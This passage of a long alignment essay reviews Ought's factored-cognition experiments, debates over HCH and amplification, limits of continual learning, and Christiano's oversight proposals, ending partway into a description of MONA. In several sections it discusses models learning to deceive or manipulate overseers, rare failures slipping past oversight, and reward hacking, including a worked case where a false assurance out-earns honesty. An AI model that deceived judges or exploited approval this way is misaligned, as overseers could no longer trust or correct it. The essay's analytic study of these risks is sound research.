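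Mathematics lies between Go and economic policy in this respect. Workers can check a proof one line at a time, so a tree of workers could recognize a correct proof even if they struggled to find one. On a policy question, they may settle on an answer only because no one in the tree can think of another objection.

### Programming in relays

Ought used people to test the part of the dispute that could be tested without better AI. From September to November 2018 it had programmers work in relays, an idea proposed by Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans explain that each player worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes, then passed a shared document and the code to someone who had not seen the problem before. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

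The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. The longest chain involved 41 players, or nearly seven hours of work, and failed at least partly because of a faulty line of code that no player found in their ten minutes. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and running out of time just reading it. Players made progress more easily when an earlier player had left them a self-contained task. In one case, the next player only had to write a fast test for prime numbers, which did not require understanding the rest of the problem.

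Four successes out of 40 is weak evidence that relays are very inefficient. The players spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, within the range that one person would have needed, so even a mildly inefficient method would have left many problems unfinished. Ought also noted that some players could not have solved the puzzles on their own, and that players needed several attempts to learn to help the next person instead of trying to get further themselves. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient on such problems.

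Wentworth took the results as a clear failure. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem alone. He thought this basically matched the published account. Goldhaber and Evans do describe cluttered notes, but they also describe a problem, Prize Strings, on which players quickly built on one another's work and got the right answer.

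The alignment researcher Rohin Shah had predicted poor results before anyone played. He expected one puzzle to take one person about five hours, and guessed that a relay would be more than 50 times slower and need some 1,500 players. He remained more hopeful than Wentworth about amplification, because he did not expect small groups to solve hard problems this way without extra tricks. His position is reasonable, but it weakens the appeal to experiment, because if both sides expect 100 volunteers to fail, their failure cannot settle what would happen with a billion imitations.

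### Splitting questions and judging answers

The relays passed work along a line, whereas HCH is a tree. Ought tested tree-structured delegation with an app called Mosaic, in which participants saw one question at a time and could delegate parts of it. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people worked mostly on SAT reading comprehension questions. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, about 12 times as long. Ought called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and thought these participants could learn to solve the questions reliably with more practice and time.

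Christiano considered a tenfold slowdown almost fatal, but these figures are not directly comparable with his. Distillation is meant to remove the tree from the finished system, so most of the overhead would come from producing the training examples. That would still be a serious expense if each example took hours of human work. Deeper trees would need more human work, at least until models could do most of the splitting.

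In March 2019 Ought switched from asking people to produce answers in pieces to asking them to judge answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku, and interesting tasks had needed extremely large trees of subquestions. A model trained by imitation may also be unable to copy a demonstration exactly, and then someone has to say which imperfect attempts are better, as with the robot that could not stack blocks as fast as a person. A method of judging answers provides this ranking, which developers can use as a reward.

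This was a significant concession for an organization testing the foundations of amplification. Splitting up the judging still relies on small pieces of human thought, but a system trained to earn good judgements is no longer imitating humans, and it may learn to mislead the judges.

Ought tested that danger by having two experts read a whole music review and answer a question about it, one honestly and the other with a deliberate falsehood. A judge who could read at most 650 characters of the review had to choose between the answers. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and another judge settled each disputed reply in the same way. The resulting trees of questions could still be large. One ran for over two months and used 22 participants, 42 sub-questions and 195 separate assignments without reaching a final answer. Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown the method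 to work reliably.

Ought (2020) then ran a simpler version, in which experts made true and false claims about film reviews by Roger Ebert and supported them with quotations. Another expert chose quotations against each claim. Judges who had not read the review assessed each step separately, and a claim passed only if they judged every step likely to be valid. At depth 0 the judges saw only the claim. Depth 1 added the quotations, and depth 2 added intermediate claims between the quotations and the main claim.

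| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about 51 per cent of the time. The improvement at greater depth is encouraging, but it depends on the rules for combining judgements, which Ought chose after seeing the data. Other rules lowered the accuracy at depth 2 to 59 or 55 per cent. The results do not show whether depth 2 was really better than depth 1. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

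The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the critic had meant as insults to immature adults. Anyone reading the whole review would have known the characters were adults from scattered remarks, such as a mention that one had graduated from college, but no short quotation made this clear. The judges had a fair view of each piece of evidence but lacked the context needed to interpret it.

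Ought hoped that deeper trees would eventually handle collections of books. The researcher Wei Dai later commented on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* that the results were not very conclusive. He could find no more recent update and asked what had happened to the further experiments.

### How errors accumulate

Early tests with language models ran into a related difficulty. When EleutherAI, a research group, had a model of the GPT-3 era work through nested arithmetic one step at a time, mistakes increased with depth because a single wrong step spoils the answer. In 2019 Ought trained the older GPT-2 to break questions into simpler ones. For example, to estimate how many cells a small frog contains, one can find the volume of the frog and divide it by the volume of a cell. The model's breakdowns matched the human ones 15 per cent of the time. These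 results don't show what current models can do, but errors still multiply in the same way.

If an answer needs 100 correct steps and each step is right 99 per cent of the time, the answer is right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If three workers do every step, the majority decides, and their errors are independent, each step is right about 99.97 per cent of the time and the whole answer about 97 per cent. Voting does not help when all the workers lack the same context, as the judges of the film review did.

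### Whether companies are a fair comparison

In 2022 Wentworth argued that ordinary working life already shows that people are bad at dividing mental work, so nobody needed special experiments to test this. For example, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expected an owner who was also a lawyer to write a much better contract than the two of them together. People have had centuries and plenty of financial incentive to solve this problem, but in his view they have not.

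An engineer in the discussion thought that replacing a team of ten with 100 people who each spent a tenth of the time would wreck a project. Ten people working together can design a better product than any one of them could, he argued, but only by constantly explaining things to one another until they share much of the same understanding. They need that understanding because the best fix for a problem with a laser is sometimes a different algorithm, or the discovery that the customer wanted something else. Martens's choice of training data is the same kind of problem, since it depended on details of another part of the method.

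Wei Dai replied that an HCH tree differs from a company in two important ways. The tree consists of copies of one person, who share the same values, unlike employees with different interests. It can also add coordinators almost without limit, while companies economize on coordination because employees are expensive. In the economic theories he had studied, conflicting interests cause most of the inefficiency of large organizations, and without those conflicts it is puzzling why organizations should work badly at all.

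Wentworth replied that he had worked in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He thought the main difficulty was information. Even honest colleagues with a common goal may not know how much a request will burden someone else, which is why prices can be useful among friends. Another participant described housemates who were honest with each other but still spent hours each week negotiating rules during the pandemic. The arguments largely stopped after they replaced most of the rules with a charge for each person's estimated risk of infection.

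These examples are good evidence that shared values do not remove the need to communicate. They are weaker evidence against Dai's point about abundant labour, as he noted, because a tree with workers to spare can use them to explain costs in detail. Shah added that copies of one model need to learn a working method only once, whereas a company has to teach it to every new employee. Wentworth accepted this advantage but thought proposals should rely on it openly and test it. The enormous size of the trees did not persuade him, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

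Dai was fairly sceptical of HCH himself and objected mainly to Wentworth's confidence. His position seems right. Evidence from companies makes it unlikely that factored cognition will work well without great care over how workers share context, but no company has ever had a million identical employees who could all follow a procedure refined over years. The competitiveness objection doesn't require a conclusion as strong as Wentworth's. If an HCH tree can eventually do everything a single long-lived mind can, but first needs years of work on its procedures, a rival who trains one system to hold the whole problem at once will still finish earlier.

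### What teams of AI agents can show

Software agents let developers test decomposition without recruiting volunteers. A developer can have one agent attempt a long task, give the same total computation to a team that divides the task, and then reduce the time or amount of text each member may use. If the team's performance did not decline as these limits tightened, that would be the kind of evidence Christiano wanted. Success by a team whose members can each read the entire project and work on it for hours would be much weaker evidence, because such a team resembles the ten engineers more than the one-day clerks.

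Success would also carry over only partly to human imitations. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning, which may teach them to plan, delegate and check results in ways that a human imitation would not. A team can also run a program to see whether it works, which gives it the kind of outside measure that Yudkowsky's self-consulting network lacked. Its success at programming would therefore be little evidence of how a tree of imitated people would fare on a question with no such test. If dividing work among many copies does prove effective, the builders of unrestricted optimizers can do it too, with copies that are individually stronger.

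## Whether an imitator can learn new subjects over weeks and months

Imitative amplification relies on short-lived workers because nobody can record enough people working for months at a time. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that even with unlimited recordings, a model that only copies people would reproduce what they could already do, but not the way they come to understand something new. People keep learning all their lives, while developers normally stop adjusting a model once they have trained it. Byrnes considers this a severe loss of capability, and his argument is the newest form of the competitiveness objection. He made it in 2025 in reply to Wyeth's plan to emulate trustworthy people by imitation learning, and published a longer version in March 2026.

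### Where a model keeps what it has learned

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They hold what the model has learned about grammar, law or chemistry, and they normally stay the same while people use it. Its activations are temporary numbers it computes while processing a particular text. If a user mentions that her dog is called Biscuit, the weights do not change, but the model can use the name as long as it stays in the context window, which is the stretch of text the model can take into account.

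Most language models are transformers, which pass each token (a word or part of a word) through a fixed series of layers. One trip through the layers, called a forward pass, produces the next token. The model adds this token to the text and starts again at the first layer. It also stores some activations from earlier tokens for use in later passes. Within a single pass, each layer can build only on the results of lower layers, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can complete in a row before it outputs a token.

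Continual learning means acquiring lasting new knowledge and skill while working. Byrnes accepts that a model can pick up facts from its context window and even imitate a few steps of weight adjustment that way. But he is concerned with larger changes, such as a 15-year-old becoming a world expert over 20 years. He thinks no set of notes could replace those 20 years, just as no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

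### From 2500 to 3500

In the 2025 debate, Byrnes proposed a thought experiment about AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also taught itself chess. Suppose its developers stop training it at an Elo rating of 2500, about the level of a grandmaster. They train a transformer on the whole history of its rise, from random play through every later stage. The transformer must then continue the history until it plays at 3500, without playing practice games or changing its weights. That is a very large gap. A player rated 1,000 points below an opponent can expect to score

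1 / (1 + 10²·⁵) ≈ 0.003

points per game, or about one win in 317 games.

Byrnes was sure that this would fail. The transformer could easily copy AlphaZero's play at any one stage, because it has examples of that play. To go further, it would have to discover what AlphaZero discovers between ratings of 2500 and 3500, which AlphaZero does by playing millions more games and adjusting its weights. He thought a person who goes from confusion to expertise over months or years is doing something similar.

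The writer Gwern thought that Byrnes overrated the difficulty, and described how a language model might teach itself Go. A Go board has 361 points, so the model can write out a position and estimate how good each move is in something like 1,000 tokens. A context window of 200,000 tokens then has room for about 200 positions, enough to consider 14 promising moves and 14 replies to each (196 positions). If a move turns out better than it looked, the model raises its estimate for that move slightly. It then learns to predict the improved estimates and goes on to another position.

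This is a plausible way to improve at Go, but it does not meet Byrnes's conditions, because the model's weights change as it learns from the improved estimates. Byrnes said he had no particular disagreement with the construction and counted it as one more system for updating weights. The context window alone could not replace those updates, because AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games, at about 200 moves each and one token per move, would fill a 200,000-token window nearly 5,000 times.

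Wyeth at first agreed that the claim about AlphaZero was certainly false. But he expected that future imitators could capture how people reach new scientific ideas, so Byrnes asked him how the two cases differed. Wyeth replied that he had not realized the claim covered future methods. He now thought the claim would hold for those methods if the imitator could use AlphaZero's game simulator and play about as many games, even if it did not use the same search and training procedure.

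Wyeth's two answers are consistent, but the second is about an easier task. Byrnes had ruled out practice games, which are how a player finds out whether a new idea works. An imitator that plays millions of games and improves from the results does much of what AlphaZero did. It might still count as an imitator if it had learned how to improve by watching AlphaZero, and the rest of the debate is mostly about whether that is possible.

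Researchers have tried a smaller version, called algorithm distillation, which trains a transformer on records of RL agents improving at a task. Byrnes was unimpressed, because a transformer trained on the agents' best play may have learned only to copy it. A better test would end the records before the agents reach their peak and see whether the transformer overtakes them. One defender of this research thought he had found such a result, but withdrew the claim after rereading the graph.

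Another participant got a modest positive result with a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step. It learned from 50-step examples to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, and it continued to learn successfully until step 100. But such a rule requires little more than a count and an average for each machine, whereas a chess player has to form new ideas.

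### The argument of March 2026

Byrnes's longer argument starts from the claim that real continual learning changes a learner permanently and has no obvious end. Each new idea can build on earlier ones, and the learner can discover things that nobody around it knows. He imagines sealing a large group of human geniuses in a virtual world for 100 years. They would come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy.

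His second premise is that the developer freezes the weights after imitation training. The model can then use only its activations to reproduce a learner whose own weights, or brain connections, change over millions of steps.

Byrnes doubts that any practical transformer can learn new subjects over weeks and months by imitating a human learner. An ideal imitator that considered every possible computer program would eventually find the one that matched the learner, including how the learner learns. Training a transformer finds only the transformer that best fits the learner's recorded behaviour. Byrnes thinks that letting the model write 10,000 tokens of reasoning first would make no difference.

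He concludes that the only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out, updating the model's weights. A developer who does that is running the learning algorithm itself and is no longer doing imitation learning. On this view, a model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics, but it cannot imitate how he learns well enough to match him after years of study in a field that its training data do not cover.

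The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Byrnes supports mainly with intuition about what fits into a forward pass. One participant remarked that ten years earlier the same intuition would have ruled out imitating an expert's eight-hour programming task, which involves learning an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes answered that such a task requires no real learning from someone who has read 2 billion lines of code, which would take about 100 years of reading day and night. That may be right, but it makes his view hard to test on ordinary work, because he can attribute almost any success to what the model already knew.

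### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes proposes a cleaner test, in which a developer removes linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training data. After training, the developer puts several linear algebra textbooks into the context window and asks difficult questions that the books do not answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail.

His reason is that the subject's concepts depend on one another. To understand eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix stretches without turning, you first have to understand matrices and how they multiply vectors. A reader can't understand a sentence in chapter 8 without having absorbed the earlier chapters. The model has to get from the words of that sentence to their meaning within one forward pass, and again for every token it writes, because its weights never change.

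A human student would also start out confused, but after some weeks the words would mean something to her because her brain had changed. Byrnes thinks this change matters much more than her notes. If she could send the notes back to herself on the first day, they would be one more textbook she did not yet understand.

A researcher in the discussion agreed that the language models of early 2026 would fail the test, but thought that larger ones might pass. A model with 100 layers can complete a chain of at most 100 dependent steps in one pass, but it can take many more by writing down its reasoning. After writing 10,000 tokens, it could have completed a chain of up to a million steps, because the top layer's output for one token can affect the bottom layer at the next. However, that output can only get back to the bottom layer through the written token. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens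 carries less than 17 bits of information, so the model has to spell out a complicated idea over many tokens and then understand it again from the text.

The same researcher suggested that stored activations could substitute for new weights. Suppose the model works out and writes down a good explanation of matrices. As it processes the last few words, it forms and stores a rich internal representation of the idea. Later passes can use this representation without working through the explanation again.

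Byrnes answers that a layer can use activations stored earlier by lower layers, but not by higher ones. The model's deepest understanding of matrices forms in the higher layers, so it isn't available in the early layers, where the model would need it to go on to eigenvectors. For the stored activations to work like new weights, the model would have to find an explanation of matrices so clear that a few early layers would be enough to understand it. Byrnes doubts that such an explanation exists for someone new to the subject.

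The researcher still found it plausible, though somewhat less so than before. RL could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try another when one did not help. This is a reasonable defence of language models in general, but a much weaker defence of pure imitators, because RL would be supplying the ability to learn. The researcher also suspected that automating AI research might require few ideas as deep as linear algebra, because much of the necessary mathematics is already in the training data. This second point does support the case for imitators, since a developer may not need a system that can found a new science.

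### A limit that rivals share

Another critic accepted most of the argument but attributed the limit to the transformer architecture rather than to imitation. The critic argued that a transformer with D layers can imitate at most a number of learning steps proportional to D in one pass, whether it was trained by imitation or by RL. A network with a large internal state that it updates at every step might escape this limit. Byrnes agreed that this was possible in principle, but he doubted that anyone could train such a network to imitate another learning algorithm, or run it without an enormous loss of efficiency. He also said that his argument supports a more general conclusion, which covers models trained by RL on checkable problems.

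If all leading models have fixed weights while in use, an imitator is at no competitive disadvantage for having them too. But before each release, rivals can still use RL to put things into the weights that no person has demonstrated, while the builder of a pure imitator has to wait for people to learn something and then copy them. This gap would grow much wider if someone invented a good method of continual learning that safety-minded developers could not use.

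### Learning without giving up imitation

Byrnes thinks that adding another learning process to an imitator might restore its ability to learn new subjects, but that the case for its safety applied only to a system trained purely by imitation. In his example, a developer trains a Pac-Man agent on games by people who were all kind to the ghosts, then lets it keep improving by reinforcement learning, with the score as its reward. He expects the agent to stop being kind very quickly. Other learning methods might do less damage, but the developer would need a separate reason to trust each one.

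Wyeth disputes that these are the only options. He wants a system trained only to imitate people, including how they learn. The developer would start with a family of learning algorithms that could describe how a person changes with experience. Training on recordings of Joe would then select the one that learns as Joe does. While in use, the system would adjust its own weights, or a very rich internal state, as Joe would have changed with the same experience.

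Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if the family included human learning. He asked why Wyeth would need anything more elaborate, since a developer could run a million copies of Joe at 100 times normal speed and have them work on AI safety. Wyeth replied that it may be hard to imitate anyone faithfully for 1,000 years, the time each copy would experience in a decade. Nobody has lived that long, so it is not clear what a faithful imitation would do.

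This answers the charge of inconsistency, because a learning process can be part of what the system imitates, but practical difficulties remain. Wyeth concedes that the developer first needs a very good continual learning algorithm, so the imitator would probably be built after systems that use such an algorithm for other purposes. The imitator would also need recordings of people learning over long periods, which are much scarcer than records of a day's work. And even a perfect copy of a person who is trustworthy today may not be trustworthy after decades of isolated study.

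A participant in the 2026 discussion suggested a simpler approach. A model with a context window of 10 million tokens, roughly what a teacher says in a year, could spend a few months learning on the job. The developer would then add its successful results to the data for the next training run. This departs from imitation because the developer chooses results by whether they worked, and no person produced them. The process would stay closer to imitation if trusted people studied the results, kept what they understood and wrote it up in their own words for the next model to copy. Learning would then be limited by how fast those people could read and write.

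By 2026 Wyeth himself was inclined to bet that small changes, such as occasionally training a model on its own reasoning, would be enough for continual learning. Byrnes would count this as real continual learning, but he does not expect a closed group of language models to get useful new concepts into their own weights that way. Even if the method works, continual learning makes the system harder to check. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that evaluators test a fixed model and assume the public will use the same one. A model that learns every day will soon differ from the tested one, whether it learns from rewards or as Joe would.

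### What experiments on continual learning have found

Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it, but Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, came close. They trained language models only on English text from before 1931, so the training data contained no computer programs. They then put some examples of Python in the context window and gave the models standard programming problems, with 100 attempts at each. The pre-1931 models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text. All the correct programs the pre-1931 models wrote were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. One model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

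These results fit Byrnes's prediction better than his critics' prediction, and they apply to imitators in particular, because the models learned mainly by predicting text. But performance improved slowly and steadily with scale, and the largest model, with 13 billion weights, was small by 2026 standards. The models also had only examples to learn from, while Byrnes's test would provide whole textbooks.

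In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 on 10,000 sums that never used zero as a number, though the digit could appear in answers such as 10. The models could not then do sums with zero, but when the experimenters held out a different digit, the models could do sums with that digit. Training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero improved them substantially, and models that had first learned English from text without arithmetic needed about half as many. So these small models could learn a new concept quickly by changing their weights, but somebody who already had the concept had to write the examples.

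Larger models do learn something from experience without changing their weights. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave leading models of early 2026 sequences of related tasks. In one sequence, a model answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have obscure names, and the layout changes halfway through. A model that remembers what it has found out needs fewer searches for later questions. The measure of learning is

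gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

If a model scores 40 out of 100 when it starts each task from scratch and 55 when it can use its experience, it has gained 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, or 25 per cent.

The best system, which kept its whole history in the context window, achieved an average gain of 25.4 per cent across six fields. When the same model had to keep its own notes instead, the gain fell to 18.2 per cent, and a more elaborate memory system using another model gained only 8.6 per cent. Models often failed to correct early mistakes even after feedback had exposed them. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, but these results suggest that memory systems would first have to improve a great deal.

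The result is not evidence that imitators are especially weak at continual learning. Companies had trained all of these models by RL as well as imitation, so the poor results came from the kind of model a pure imitator would compete with. Asawa and colleagues did not test methods that change the models' weights, and their sequences of tens of tasks are much shorter than a career.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared such methods on a small model with 8 billion weights. With one method, which rewrote the model's instructions after each stage of training, the model quickly improved at financial questions but lost almost all of the improvement when the subject changed to biology. Only SDFT, which trains the model on new material while keeping it close to its earlier self, left the model at or above its starting level in all three subjects. But when facts in Wikipedia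 changed, SDFT damaged the model's knowledge of facts that had stayed the same. RL handled the changed facts best but did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where the rewards were noisy.

If the same pattern holds in larger models, a developer who rules out RL gives up the best method for some kinds of learning but loses little in others. None of the eight methods worked well in every case. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* also found systematic failures, both in systems that look up new information and in systems that train on it. So in 2026, rivals had not yet gained the large advantage that Byrnes expects from continual learning.

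### A new construction in mathematics

In the discussion of his March 2026 argument, Byrnes also supported his view by saying that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frames, despite their impressive results. In October OpenAI published an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems it is hard to find solutions even slightly better than those of standard methods. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, as saying that this one "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of encoding information, and the test checks an encoding by making small random changes. Moshkovitz added that specialists would have expected one of two other codes.

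This makes Byrnes's observation out of date as a general statement about language models. It weakens his main argument less, because he does not count new combinations of familiar ideas as real learning, and a construction inside one proof is much smaller than a new field that takes years to build. He had also said that an earlier mathematical system relied on a proof-checking program to identify valid proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one. The Unique Games proof also has a computer-checked version.

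The proof provides even less evidence about pure imitators. Developers train models for mathematics largely by RL, and the new code may depend heavily on that training. If so, an unrestricted optimizer can produce some new ideas without continual learning, but an imitator whose weights are also fixed may not be able to.

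## Christiano's replacement for exact imitation

Christiano did not expect exact imitation to be possible, so in 2018 he instead based his argument for safety on the claim that no part of the system would be working towards a harmful result. A model could then make many mistakes without becoming dangerous.

The competitiveness objection assumes that the safety guarantee holds only while a system does what the imitated people would do. If safety comes from supervision instead, that assumption is false, and a developer may train a model to do things no person would have done. To answer the objection, Christiano then has to show that the supervision works.

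### How each model helps to supervise the next

In each round, a person and copies of the previous model work as an amplified team, which oversees the model in training. This assumes that the team is more capable than its members, which depends on whether people can divide up mental work. The team needs to be only slightly more capable than the model it oversees, because it corrects the model's actions as they come and does not have to write down a goal that stays correct however capable the model becomes.

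The overseer then judges what the model does, and for this it needs access to the model's reasoning as well as intelligence. Someone who reads the code of Yudkowsky's cube solver, which secretly sends phone signals, may notice only some odd memory operations. With informed oversight, the overseer can also examine the reasoning behind them. Christiano suggested training an explainer that shares the model's weights, so that it can draw on the information the model had when it wrote the program. This assumes the explanations are honest. If the explainer learns to say whatever satisfies the overseer, the overseer won't find out about the signals.

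Oversight during training also misses rare failures. If a model misbehaves in one decision out of 10 million, an overseer who checks 100,000 decisions has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. After release, the same model would misbehave about 100 times in a billion decisions. Christiano called this the problem of reliability, and wanted training methods aimed at a model's worst behaviour instead of its average. Developers could search for situations in which the model is likely to fail and train it on them, prove that it cannot fail in certain ways, or understand its internals well enough to see why it won't fail. He assumed that one of these methods, or a combination, would work on models nearly as capable as their overseers.

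If everything has worked so far, the developer can trust the finished model and use copies of it to oversee a stronger one. Every round has to succeed. If each round had an independent 99 per cent chance of keeping the system safe, the chance that the first 20 rounds all succeeded would be about 82 per cent.

Christiano considered informed oversight and reliability hard problems, but in 2018 he saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. He told Yudkowsky he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if someone convinced him that either was impossible. *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts, lists other evidence that could change his mind, such as whether AI systems become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight.

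Christiano and another researcher discussed how much error the scheme could tolerate, using a thought experiment in which people try to assist aliens whose minds and culture they barely understand. Christiano thought a reasonable training procedure could teach the people to help the aliens a great deal without causing a catastrophe. The other researcher doubted this, because avoiding every catastrophe might require knowing countless details about the aliens. He later became more hopeful, since there are few ways to destroy a civilization and most are easy to recognize. Christiano makes a similar point in an essay on Arbital, where he says that even a very vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed.

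That is a good reason to expect a well-meaning assistant to avoid the worst mistakes. But the people in the thought experiment are already trying to help, and informed oversight and reliability are meant to ensure that a model is too.

### Copying a conclusion or earning a good mark

Imitative amplification trains the model to reproduce the overseer's answers. In approval-based amplification, the model gives its own answer, the overseer scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

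Suppose the engineer and the earlier models conclude that the cooling system could fail without the operators noticing, because the pump and its warning light share a fuse. They support this conclusion with a long calculation. The table shows how each method might treat four answers from the model being trained.

| Model's answer | Imitation | Approval (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's own conclusion, with the calculation | Correct | 8 |
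| The shared fuse, without the calculation | Error | 6 |
| A second possible failure that the overseer had missed | Error | 10 |
| A confident, false assurance that the system is safe | Error | 0 if the overseer notices, 9 if not |

Training a model to imitate the overseer raises the probability of the overseer's own words and lowers the probability of every other answer. If the calculation is too hard for the model, this does little to favor the honest short answer over the false assurance. The robot that could not stack blocks as fast as a person had the same problem. Training on approval favors the best answer the model can produce, and it can also reward an answer better than the overseer's.

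It can also reward a lie. If the overseer notices the false assurance with probability p, that answer earns 9(1 − p) on average. The honest short answer earns 6, so lying earns more on average if the overseer catches fewer than a third of the lies. Imitation would never reward this lie, because the overseer would not have told it.

Hubinger expected approval to train models more efficiently, because judging work is usually easier than doing it. The engineer's team might need a day to write one good conclusion, but could mark dozens of attempts in that time. A reader objected that a mark contains far less information than a demonstration. A mark from 0 to 10 carries less than 4 bits, while a page of text carries thousands. Hubinger replied that RL often learns more from evaluations than behaviour cloning does from demonstrations. Both may be right, at different stages of training. A model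 that knows nothing about cooling systems will learn faster from examples, because none of its own attempts will deserve a good mark. Once it can write plausible answers, it can learn from marks which of its mistakes matter.

Christiano also preferred approval because, in 2019, he thought imitation would run into serious trouble once the overseer became more capable than the model could ever be. Copying the overseer as closely as possible would then no longer give good results. Wei Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child, and make them harder only while the model kept learning. This might work, but a model that learns only simplified answers lacks some of the capability that amplification was meant to provide. Christiano wrote that he could see why an imitator would be at a disadvantage, but not why an approval-trained agent would be at a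 serious disadvantage compared with one trained by ordinary RL.

### What approval gives up

Perfect training in imitative amplification would produce HCH, a tree of people whose behavior researchers can reason about. Hubinger pointed out that nobody knows what perfect approval training would produce. Each person in the resulting tree would work with models that have learned to find the answers that person will rate most highly. He thought it extremely likely that such models could exploit human approval.

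One possible fix is for the person to write an answer first and then mark the model's answer by how closely it matches, which brings the method back to imitation. Hubinger was sceptical even of this, because seeing the model's answer might change the person's mind about what makes a good answer. Developers could also train an imitation of HCH first and then use it to judge a more capable model. The judge would have the properties of a group of people, but the model it judges would not.

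William Saunders, who worked with Ought, agreed that imitation seemed safer but thought the difference was less clear-cut. He wanted to use imitation wherever possible and approval only where necessary. He worried that an imitative tree might be unable to solve many problems without searching for the answer that people rate most highly. For example, to improve on the ways people already divide up a problem, the tree might have to generate many options and keep the one that looks best. That search would bring back the danger that imitation was supposed to avoid.

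The people in the tree could follow instructions not to run such searches, but then the tree could do less. Hubinger accepted that there were very good reasons to think HCH might not be competitive, and he considered this more likely than a carefully instructed HCH being unsafe. So the competitiveness objection applies most strongly to the safest version of the scheme. Christiano's preferred version is more competitive because it depends more on the overseer being trustworthy.

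### Yudkowsky's rejoinders

Yudkowsky thought this trust was misplaced, because human judges "are not secure systems" and a much smarter model would learn to manipulate them. Christiano argues that the judges include earlier models and should always be more capable than the model they are judging.

Overseers might not stay ahead of the models they train. Hubinger described a version of imitative amplification in which the overseer is guaranteed to be at least as strong as the target that the model copies. He confirmed to a reader that the guarantee does not cover the model, which might find a more efficient method and surpass its target. Approval-based training makes this harder to prevent because it rewards a model for doing better than its overseer.

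Yudkowsky had also objected that any method for making a powerful AI imitate people faithfully could be used to align it directly. In Christiano's scheme, informed oversight and reliability are such methods, but they only have to control a model slightly more capable than the last, and imitation is just one way to train it. This answers the charge of circularity well, but it gives imitation a much smaller role than it had in the original case for safety.

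Christiano replied that every other approach faces the same difficulties. MIRI was working on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason, make decisions and trust its successors. Christiano did not think that progress there would make it much easier to detect hidden side effects or prevent rare failures, and he said that working on it looked like procrastination. He thought agent foundations might help more if researchers gave up large-scale machine learning, but considered that a very serious handicap. Yudkowsky did not claim to have a better solution. He said that no MIRI paper showed how to align a powerful AI, and that he would recommend giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

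This counterargument is a fair point about what safety researchers should work on, but it does not help with the competitiveness objection, because someone building an unrestricted optimizer can skip informed oversight and reliability.

### Judging a plan before anyone carries it out

Byrnes, who rejects amplification, thinks approval may still be worth keeping. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), he builds on a distinction the researcher Abram Demski drew in 2018. An agent that wants a person's future approval may plan to deceive that person to get it. If the agent instead asks what the person thinks of the plan now, before the deception, the person will say it is a terrible plan.

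Byrnes finds the same pattern in human pride. Someone who admires an honest friend may want very much to impress that friend, but would be ashamed to do it by lying. They imagine the friend's disapproval as soon as they think of the lie, even if the friend would never find out. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a capable mind can work this way at least some of the time.

Building such an AI poses two problems. The first is that a person considers several plans per second, so no human supervisor could check all of an AI's plans. The AI would need a learned substitute for the supervisor, which might be wrong. The second problem is that the supervisor's knowledge limits what the AI can do. If the AI considers an idea in nanotechnology that the supervisor has never heard of, the imagined supervisor has no opinion about it. Byrnes says he does not know whether either problem can be solved.

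### MONA

Google DeepMind tested a related idea on language models. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, that draws on Christiano's earlier work on approval. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent's early action lets it cheat later and earn a high reward for something its developers did not want.

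In ordinary RL, an agent in situation s learns to choose the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

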